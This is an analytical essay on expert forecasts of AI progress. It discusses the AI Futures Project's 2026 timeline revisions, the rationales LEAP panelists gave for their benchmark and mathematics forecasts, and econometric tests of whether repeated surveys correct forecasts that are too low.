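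*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled their speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. At that rate, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI in 21 months, reaching the Automated Coder level in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier, partly because the full model allows AI to accelerate its own development.

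The result depends heavily on the first number, and the evidence for it conflicts. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about four times on average. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR believed this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. With the other two estimates unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

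The authors called the August revision slight and said their evidence had improved more than their forecasts had changed. Their dates assumed development as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. LEAP's questions make no such assumption, so a LEAP panelist who agreed with the authors about the technology could reasonably give later dates.

### The November revision

The third revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

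A company that no longer needs human researchers doesn't need human programmers either, so the new forecast implies that every forecaster's median for the Automated Coder is 2027 or earlier. That is at least two years earlier than Lifland's August median and at least one year earlier than Halstead's.

The biggest single reason given was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

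METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

This clearly surprised the forecasters, who had set the question themselves and revised their forecasts sharply within a week. But the 80% is a guess, and Anthropic had most of the supporting evidence removed from the public version of METR's report. The forecast also depended on the method. The group's main model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in productivity reported by staff gave mid-2028.

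The group also compared progress with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. In November, they judged that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, because the first averages many measures and the second concerns only one. A forecaster who relied on the average would have had little warning of the November result.

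The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought many of them overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the acceleration. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time*. TheSAR forecast in that post puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Mowshowitz is right about the delay, a survey taken just before and just after METR's report would have measured when people accepted the evidence, and the report would have been credited with the effect of months of earlier news.

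Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made the opposite complaint, that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. Many people who expect superintelligence to take longer doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every field. METR's report on the automation of AI research has no bearing on that doubt. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments.

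These published revisions can't replace LEAP's missing data, because they come from a few people who chose to make AI forecasting a large part of their work and who influence one another. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate in August, for example, was partly a concession to Lifland's and Greenblatt's views. When several of these forecasters revise in the same direction, that is weaker evidence than the same shift among as many LEAP panelists answering separately.

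## The reasons panelists gave for their forecasts

LEAP's panelists write a few sentences, which FRI calls a rationale, to explain each forecast. On questions about AI capability, panelists who expected slow progress usually named an obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, while those who expected fast progress usually extended a recent trend. In mathematics, the trends continued and most of the obstacles had little visible effect.

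### How FRI sorts the reasons

Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues. More than 600,000 came from experts and superforecasters, and the public wrote the rest. The average expert rationale was 92 words long. Superforecasters exceeded 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts.

For each question, FRI compares the reasons behind high forecasts with those behind low ones, groups them by theme and quotes examples. This shows what panelists at the two ends disagree about, but it doesn't explain why others gave forecasts close to the median. FRI also uses words like "many" and "several" instead of counts to describe how common an argument was.

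### FrontierMath

Panelists who expected fast progress often began by citing gains on older benchmarks. One noted that the best MATH score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and that scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had gone from the mid-30s to above 80%. FrontierMath scores seemed to be following a similar pattern, with the record rising from about 1% to 19% in less than a year.

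Panelists also had reasons to expect the trend to last. The leading system was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and such models were still new. More computing time per problem might raise their scores further. Mathematics suits the way companies train these models, because a computer can often check the answer and reward the model automatically.

Panelists with low forecasts doubted there was enough good training material, because mathematicians rarely write down their full reasoning on hard problems. One mathematician thought language models only reproduced patterns in language and might never excel at complex mathematics. Others doubted that AI companies cared enough about the subject. One panelist expected FrontierMath to last longer than earlier benchmarks because its designers had aimed for the limits of human ability rather than the limits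 of current AI.

Panelists on both sides cited the S-curve, in which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. One panelist expected progress to speed up until scores neared 50%, while others thought the fastest progress was already over. Growth on a symmetrical S-curve is fastest halfway to the ceiling, so if growth was already slowing at 19%, the ceiling had to be below 38%. The record score passed 38% before the end of 2025.

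The panelist who expected a speedup had observed jumps of about five points every couple of months. Continuing at that pace from April 2025, without a speedup, gives about 40% by the end of the year, almost exactly the actual result. A straight line through the earlier scores gives about 34%. The median expert forecast was 31%, lower than either, perhaps because the record had not changed between April and the time most of the experts answered.

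A panelist in Wave 3 cited an estimate of faster progress, in which scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks take a little over two years to go from 10% to 90%. If scores follow an S-curve, that pace would take FrontierMath from 19% in April 2025 to about 50% at the end of 2025 and 87% at the end of 2026. The projection was too high for 2025 but is close to the latest record, although correcting faulty problems accounts for part of the later rise.

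### The Millennium Prize Problems

Panelists with high forecasts on this question most often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said the company was close to solving one of the problems and suggested it would take a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk.

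The high forecasters were right to expect a breakthrough, but this was a poor reason to expect one. The problem that AI helped to solve was the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof came about four months after the period Hassabis had given. One panelist had named the Riemann hypothesis as well suited to AI, comparing it to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved with extensive computer checking.

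Other high forecasters cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising FrontierMath scores. They thought modest improvements would be enough if AI worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software. They also tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, so they disagreed with the low forecasters partly over what the question meant.

Panelists who gave low forecasts replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could use known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Several panelists thought AI would need an entirely new design. Another reason was that AI might need a different kind of training to surpass the best mathematicians than to match them.

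Many also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution, with or without AI, would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for a solution involving AI by the same dates were 10%, 20% and 60%.

The median expert expected little more than the historical rate for the two earlier dates. This closeness may be a coincidence, because the median combines forecasts from experts who reasoned in different ways, and some of them were allowing for the two-year wait for the prize.

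### Programming, forecasting and long tasks

Some panelists expected AI to master programming benchmarks quickly. In Wave 3, one thought the best models, including open-weight models (which anyone can download), would fully solve SWE-Bench Verified by 2027.

Such optimism was excessive in the AI Digest's separate survey, whose respondents overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-Bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, some had argued that the benchmark's tasks suited reasoning models and that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it. Both arguments were plausible, but neither included an estimate of the effect's size.

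The same respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. Companies were more willing to publish such scores than these respondents expected, so those who made low forecasts for this reason may still have judged AI's hacking ability correctly.

On ForecastBench, one superforecaster expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard". According to Good Judgment, AI would need to judge its own confidence well and handle many unusual kinds of question. AI caught up within months, so the last improvements didn't take unusually long, even if they were unusually hard.

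Other superforecasters expected AI to win early but thought the victory would mean little. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Panelists thought AI was weaker on geopolitics, where data are scarce and context matters more.

The professional forecasters' lead in Metaculus's quarterly contests gives that view some support. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the lead at 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The margins of error overlap, so the lead may not have grown, and the results predate the newest models. Still, the results suggest that matching the professionals on one set of questions doesn't guarantee matching them on another.

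For long software tasks, the most useful reasons come from Wave 1, when panelists forecast the general speed of AI progress. One panelist noted that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold increase in time horizons each year, or a doubling every four to six months. Panelists who expected slow progress pointed to energy, computing costs, poor reliability and the need for a new kind of AI. Time horizons then grew faster than even the optimistic panelist's range, at least until May 2026.

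### The limitations panelists expected to remain

FRI also asked panelists directly what was holding AI back. In Wave 1, they described AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. FRI grouped the answers into seven and asked in Wave 2 what percentage of the panel's experts would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. A limitation is serious if it continues to restrict AI's economic value or practical impact. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these forecasts from the experts:

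| Limitation | Median forecast | Range for the middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice its own errors or keep learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Poor performance in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Poor performance on unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
| False or invented information | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Difficulty working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
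| Lack of long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Panelists largely agreed that engineers could solve the memory problem and disagreed mainly about when. Many saw no clear way to make AI recognise what it doesn't know. On robotics, panelists noted that companies have to collect much of the training data by running robots in the real world, which is hard to do on a large scale. Ordinary Americans distinguished much less between the limitations, and their median forecasts were between 25% and 35% for every one.

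These figures are forecasts of a future vote, with the same weakness as the progress scenarios, but they help explain how someone could expect high benchmark scores and remain sceptical about AI. The limitation on reasoning explicitly excludes mathematics and coding, the subjects of FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. The three limitations experts thought most likely to last concern self-correction, physical work and unfamiliar situations. A high score on a fixed set of written problems is weak evidence of ability in the first two areas and leaves much of the third untested.

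This question also shows that summarising rationales without counting them can make a panel seem to agree more than it did. FRI describes low forecasts for the first limitation in the table as "scarce", yet a quarter of experts gave 30% or less. Perhaps those experts wrote short explanations, or FRI considered only much lower forecasts to be low.

### Which reasons survived

FrontierMath scores rose despite the predicted shortage of mathematical training data. A shortage may have slowed the rise, but one severe enough to justify the low forecasts should have had a visible effect. The claim that companies were not interested in mathematics was already weak when it was made, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

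The benchmark's design also did not protect it for long. Its problems are mostly unpublished, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that keeping test questions private had little effect on saturation.

The biggest obstacle to high scores was faulty problems in the benchmark. Panelists argued at length about whether AI could find the right answers, but FRI's summary of their rationales contains no argument about whether the benchmark's answers were correct.

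The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the view that AI could contribute only easy results, and AI's wider use in research is further evidence. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures rely on mathematicians' own accounts, and some may have overstated AI's contribution or been reluctant to admit how much it helped.

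The claim that AI would need a new design first is harder to judge, because companies publish little about how their best models work and panelists could disagree about how much has to change before a design counts as new. The claim is therefore easy to defend after almost any result.

A high score doesn't necessarily refute an objection to what a benchmark measures, since people can hold the objection and still expect AI to score well. When AI caught up on ForecastBench, this did not contradict the superforecasters who had expected an early but unimpressive win. But some of these objections can be tested. If success at Olympiad problems were no evidence of research ability, progress in the two should have diverged, but so far AI has advanced quickly in both.

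### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A rationale may not show how a panelist reached a forecast, because people can choose a number by instinct and explain it afterwards. Several panelists admitted to relying on intuition. FRI's prizes for good rationales encourage panelists to take care, but they may also favour clever arguments over the plain ones that decided the forecast. In the open question about AI's limitations, FRI told panelists they were likely to win if they named an important limitation that others rarely mentioned.

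The same reason can also support different forecasts. In Wave 1, one panelist used METR's trend to argue that AI would be able to do weeks or months of work by 2030, and considered this moderate progress. Another used the same trend to argue for rapid progress. Panelists can agree on a number for opposite reasons, too. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed technology companies' high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

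FRI has not shown that panelists who abandon a stated reason also change their forecasts. It could test this by randomly selecting half of the panelists who cited a data shortage, showing them evidence that the shortage had eased, and asking both halves to forecast again. If the two halves gave similar forecasts, the shortage was probably not what had kept their forecasts low.

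## Whether repeated questioning corrects low forecasts

A panel's second forecast of a benchmark score will usually be more accurate than its first, even if the panelists have learned nothing from taking part. Nobody appears to have measured how much repeated questioning itself improves forecasts of AI benchmarks. Research on economic surveys suggests that professional forecasters absorb most news within a year but can misjudge a long trend for decades, even while forecasting it every few months.

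### Four reasons for a better forecast

Suppose FRI asks its panel again in mid-2027 about the FrontierMath record at the end of that year, and the new forecasts turn out closer to the result than those from 2025. Less could change before the deadline, and the panelists had new evidence, such as the scores of recent models. They may also have changed their methods after feedback on their earlier forecasts, or answering the first time may have led them to think harder about the question and follow the subject more closely.

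Of the factors that could improve later forecasts, only feedback and the experience of answering come from the panel. Someone outside LEAP would also have a shorter period to predict and more evidence to use.

Forecasts become more accurate as the date they are for gets closer, but having less time left doesn't raise them. If the record on a benchmark is 60% and six months pass without a new one, a sensible forecaster lowers their forecast for the end of the year, because AI companies have less time to beat it. When low forecasts rise, evidence, feedback or further thought is a more likely cause.

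FRI could remove the effect of time by comparing forecasts made equally far ahead, such as one from December 2025 for December 2026 and one from December 2026 for December 2027. But some years are easier to predict than others, so FRI would need many questions to detect an improvement.

### Testing whether forecasts moved far enough

A forecast can move in the right direction and still not move far enough. The standard test for this comes from economics, where Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared each revision of the average forecast with the error that remained afterwards. They published the final version in 2015. Their equation is:

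outcome − latest forecast = *c* + *β* × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + chance

If forecasters used all the available news, the size of a revision wouldn't help predict the remaining error, and the slope *β* would be zero. A positive slope means the average forecast moved too little, so the outcome tended to lie even further in the direction of the revision.

The slope also measures how slowly forecasters absorb news. In the "sticky-information" model, a fixed share of forecasters, *λ*, misses the news in each round and the rest absorb all of it, so the slope equals *λ* / (1 − *λ*).

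In an invented example, a panel's average forecast for a benchmark is 40 in one wave and 50 in the next, and the actual score is 70. The revision is 10 and the remaining error is 20, so the slope is 20 / 10, or 2. That makes *λ* two-thirds, so the panel absorbs one-third of the news in each wave. If all the news arrived just before the second wave, the average in the next three waves would be 56.7, 61.1 and 64.1.

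One question can't establish this, because the remaining 20 points have two possible explanations. The evidence for a score of 70 may have been available at the second wave, in which case the panel neglected it. Or a company may have released an unexpectedly strong model a month later, in which case 50 was a sensible forecast. Such surprises go in both directions and average out over many independent questions, but benchmarks that jump because of the same model are not independent.

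Even four decades of quarterly surveys give an imprecise estimate of how much news forecasters absorb. Using US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies that professional forecasters absorbed about 45% of the news each quarter, with a margin of error from roughly 30% to 80%. Through Wave 10, FRI had not reported any benchmark question with two forecasts and an outcome.

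If forecasters absorbed 45% of what remained of a piece of news each quarter, they would absorb about 91% of it within a year. FRI plans to repeat its questions yearly, so if its panelists update as quickly, they will have little old news left to absorb when they answer again. If a panel's forecasts were still too low after a year, the cause would probably be something other than slow updating.

The test can't show why forecasts move slowly. Economists who sell their forecasts may revise them less than they think they should, to seem consistent to clients. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this would produce the same positive slope. They doubt it is the main reason, because they found similar results for consumers and for expectations inferred from financial markets. LEAP's panelists have no clients for these forecasts, but some may still dislike contradicting their earlier answers.

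Forecasters also respond to some news faster than to other news. Professional forecasters adjusted with shorter delays a few quarters into US recessions, and with little delay shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably as hard for LEAP's panelists to miss as those events. A benchmark record that rises by a few points every month or two is easier to overlook.

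Another version of the test compares each revision with the one before. It doesn't need an outcome, so it is useful when deadlines are years away. If forecasters absorb news gradually, a rise tends to be followed by another. In the invented example, the revision of 10 points would be followed by one of 6.7 without any further news. The test needs at least three rounds, but by July 2026 FRI had asked its social-impact question only twice.

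The AI Futures Project's members have published enough revisions for a rough check of whether they absorb new evidence slowly. Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for the Automated Coder in April and August 2026, and the group brought its forecasts forward again in November. Slow absorption would produce this pattern, which also fits Mowshowitz's complaint that the November changes were months overdue. But three genuine surprises in a row could produce it too.

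### How a panel can pass the test and still forecast too low

Suppose a panel revises three forecasts by +10, 0 and −10 points, and each outcome is 20 points above the latest forecast. The revisions don't help predict the errors, so the slope is zero and the whole bias is in the constant, *c*. A panel that always expected progress to slow down soon could produce results like these.

Interest rate forecasts provide a real example, though they were too high rather than too low. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) analysed two long-running surveys of professional forecasters. US interest rates fell for decades, and the forecasters adjusted only partially to this. Between 1992 and 2016, one survey's average forecast of the ten-year government bond rate three quarters ahead was about half a percentage point too high. The slope was −0.02, so by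 the usual test these forecasters were responding to news almost perfectly.

The forecasters answered every quarter and could compare each forecast with the result within a year. The typical forecaster stayed for about four years, far longer than LEAP has existed. Practice and quick feedback were not enough to remove the error. The decline in rates looks steadier in hindsight than it did at the time, since rates could have turned upwards in any of those years. However, the average error was more than four times its standard error.

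This is the most worrying precedent for AI benchmark scores, which have also moved mostly in one direction. A panelist can respond sensibly to every new model and still assume each time that the next one will improve less.

Slow absorption makes a steep trend harder to follow. If news justifies raising a forecast by *g* points in every wave, the average forecast eventually lags by *g* × *λ* / (1 − *λ*) points. With *λ* at two-thirds and three points of good news per wave, the average stays six points too low until the good news stops, however often FRI asks.

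If past data show that a survey's average forecast moves too little, the survey's users can move it further themselves by adding the slope multiplied by the latest revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that this would have reduced the average squared error of economic forecasts by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Nobody yet has the data to choose a slope for AI benchmarks.

### Why individuals can overreact while the average underreacts

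The average forecast can move too little even when individual forecasters move too much. Bordalo and colleagues ran the test on 22 series of forecasts on subjects such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. For the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 series and significantly so in nine, which means that the average tended to move too little. For individual forecasts, the slope was negative in 14 series and significantly so in eight, which means that people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far.

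Their explanation is that forecasters notice different things. Each one overreacts to what they have noticed and doesn't react to what only others have noticed. Suppose three panelists forecast 40 for a score that will be 70. One of them tries a new model, is impressed and raises their forecast to 80, while the other two haven't heard of it and stay at 40. That panelist's forecast is now 10 points too high, but the average has risen only to 53.3, which is still almost 17 points too low.

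If LEAP's panelists behave like this, urging each of them to react more strongly would make the impressed panelist's forecast worse. Making sure all three had seen the evidence would help more. FRI already does some of this by giving panelists shared background information.

Random noise can also look like overreaction. If a panelist accidentally enters a number that is too high, the revision is too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast, which produces a negative slope even if the panelist did not overreact. To avoid this, Bordalo and colleagues also used revisions to forecasts for one date to predict errors for another, and still found overreaction. FRI could do the same with FrontierMath, because panelists forecast the score for three dates.

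The economist Jeff Fuhrer, however, found that individual respondents in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers significantly underreact to new information. Bordalo and colleagues also found underreaction in individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates, so individuals do not always overreact or always underreact.

Fuhrer has also argued that professional forecasters tend to move back towards the group after departing from it. LEAP's panelists can see how others answered, so when the group's forecast is too low, a panelist who was right to forecast higher may lower their forecast because it differs from the group's.

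### Training, teams and practice

The best evidence on what makes forecasters better comes from the tournament that produced most of the superforecasters. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), participants forecast the same events in a series of competitions, with judging criteria set in advance. Several research groups took part, so they could try different ways of improving forecasts.

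One of those groups, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course in probability and some to teams that shared information and discussed their reasoning. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Because the assignment was random, these are causal effects. The project also put its most accurate forecasters together in elite teams. These teams did very well, but it is harder to tell how much teamwork contributed because their members were already unusually skilled.

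Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later found in the same project's data that the most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and in small steps. Frequent updating may improve accuracy, or people who follow the news closely may both update more often and forecast better. In the second case, sending a busy economist more surveys would help only if the surveys also made them follow the news.

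LEAP is a weaker treatment than either of the two that worked. Its panelists don't debate each forecast in teams, and its main purpose is to record what experts think, rather than to train them. So although the tournament shows that people can learn to forecast better, it doesn't show that they can learn this from answering LEAP's surveys alone.

Skill at forecasting politics doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. Murphy and colleagues note that superforecasters stayed unusually accurate over several years of geopolitical tournaments. But Todd compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

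Superforecasters seem to have adjusted. They raised their forecasts of AI's social impact about twice as much as the experts did, and by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Habits learned in earlier tournaments may have helped them change their minds. But they started lower on social impact, so they had more room to rise, and they had given no earlier forecast for eight-hour tasks to compare with.

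Repetition could improve a panel's combined forecast even if no panelist learned anything. FRI plans to use results to identify its most accurate panelists and see how their views differ from everyone else's. It could then give their forecasts more weight. Whether this works depends on the same panelists staying accurate. Superforecasters did, but research that Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite found that the best economic forecasters in one period were no more likely than others to be the best in the next.

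A short forecasting record on AI benchmarks could easily mislead. After a year of surprisingly high scores, the panelists with the best records will mostly be those who gave the highest forecasts. Some will have understood the technology better, and others may be enthusiasts who would have forecast just as high if progress had stalled. Only a period of slower progress would reliably distinguish the two groups.

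### How answering a survey changes later answers

Taking part in a survey can change what people think about its subject. LEAP's panelists read background material, write out their reasons and know that more questions are coming. A panelist who first heard of FrontierMath in Wave 1 may now notice news about it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey of consumers shows that repeated questioning can change people's forecasts. Households stay in the survey for up to a year and new ones keep joining, so researchers can compare experienced and new respondents in the same month. Experienced respondents tend to give lower inflation forecasts and to be less uncertain about them, most likely because the first interview prompts people to pay attention to prices and look for information.

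The effect is probably smaller for AI experts, who were already following the subject, and it could go in either direction. A panelist who has written a careful argument for slow progress may be more reluctant to abandon that view than someone who has never had to defend a forecast. Prizes for accuracy counter this reluctance, but mainly on questions that FRI will resolve soon.

LEAP's results give little sign that answering surveys raises forecasts. Experts' forecasts of AI's social impact rose, while the public's barely changed. If answering surveys raised forecasts, the public's should have risen most, because they had the most to learn. Experts may have raised theirs more because they saw more of the evidence. This comparison covers only one question, though, and members of the public spend less time on each survey.

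### Why benchmarks are a harder case

Tournament forecasters could learn from the results of many questions that resolved within months. LEAP's panelists have had only one such result on the capability questions discussed here, so they can't tell whether they habitually forecast too low or were unlucky once.

The questions may also become obsolete before anyone has learned much from them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A panel that repeats a question every year would then get two or three sets of forecasts before there was nothing left to predict. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

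An advantage of benchmarks is that a record can't fall, so panelists who forecast 75% on FrontierMath for 2030 can already see from scores on the corrected problems that their forecast was too low, years before FRI settles the question.

But this early feedback never shows that a forecast was too high. Panelists who correct every error as soon as it becomes visible will keep raising their forecasts, and the panel could end up forecasting too high while seeming to learn from its mistakes.

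It is also hard to know what to learn from a miss. A panelist who forecast 31% and saw a result of 40.7% could add ten points to every future forecast, assume a faster trend, or widen their range without moving the middle. These changes lead to very different forecasts for 2030. The score alone doesn't show which is right, especially when the benchmark turns out to contain faulty problems.

### Comparing panelists with new recruits

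The clearest way to isolate the effect of being on the panel is to ask long-standing panelists and new recruits the same question on the same day. Both groups then have the same time left until the deadline and access to the same news, so if the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their forecasts comes from having been on the panel.

FRI could separate feedback from the experience of answering by sending a report on past accuracy to a random half of the long-standing panelists. The averages in this table are invented:

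| Group | Average forecast of the same score |
|---|---|
| Long-standing panelists, when first asked | 60 |
| New recruits, today | 80 |
| Long-standing panelists without an accuracy report, today | 82 |
| Long-standing panelists with an accuracy report, today | 86 |

The panelists who received a report raised their forecasts by 26 points, from 60 to 86. New recruits, who had never answered before, forecast 80, so new evidence and the passage of time account for 20 of those points. The panel therefore accounts for six points, two from the experience of answering and four from the report, rather than the 26 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

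Whether those last six points are a correction depends on the actual score. If the score is 90, the panel will have helped. If it is 81, the new recruits and the panelists without a report will each have been off by one point, and the report will have made the other panelists' forecasts less accurate.

It is hard to find recruits who are like the panelists. If FRI invited more experts now, they might differ from the panelists because the most enthusiastic people joined in 2025. A better design would recruit everyone at once and randomly choose who starts immediately and who waits a year. FRI would also have to allow for drop-out, because people who have completed a year of surveys are more committed than people who have just signed up.

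The test would require recruiting many people. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 250 panelists with 100 recruits would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and the whole effect in the invented table is smaller than that. At LEAP's original response rate of 7%, finding even 100 recruits would take more than 1,400 invitations.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not appear to have published such a test. Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat questions to see how views change "both in aggregate and within individuals", which means comparing the panel's answers with its own earlier ones. FRI did that in Wave 8 by matching panelists' new answers with their old ones, and its summary doesn't mention a group of newcomers.

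The closest available comparison is a separate survey of economists and AI experts that overlapped with LEAP's February 2026 wave. Its experts considered rapid AI progress half as likely as LEAP's experts did. LEAP's panel may have learned to expect more from AI, but differences in recruitment or timing could also explain the gap.

The two groups also expressed different amounts of uncertainty. For US economic growth in 2030, the separate survey's experts gave a typical range of 1.0% to 4.1%, with a one-in-ten chance of a result below the range and the same chance of one above it. LEAP's experts gave a range almost half as wide again, 0.6% to 5.1%, although the two groups' central forecasts were nearly the same, at 2.7% and 2.5%. Perhaps months of surprising AI results had made LEAP's panelists less sure of their forecasts. If so, the main effect of experience on the panel might be wider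 ranges, which a comparison of medians would not show.

FRI could make a cheaper comparison with the data it already has. Some panelists may have answered the social-impact question in Wave 8 but not in Wave 1. If their Wave 8 forecasts were similar to those of people who answered both times, having answered the question before probably made little difference. The group that answered only in Wave 8 would be small, and its members may have skipped Wave 1 for reasons that also affect their forecasts. They would also have taken part in other waves, so the comparison could show the effect of repeating one question but not the effect of belonging to the panel.
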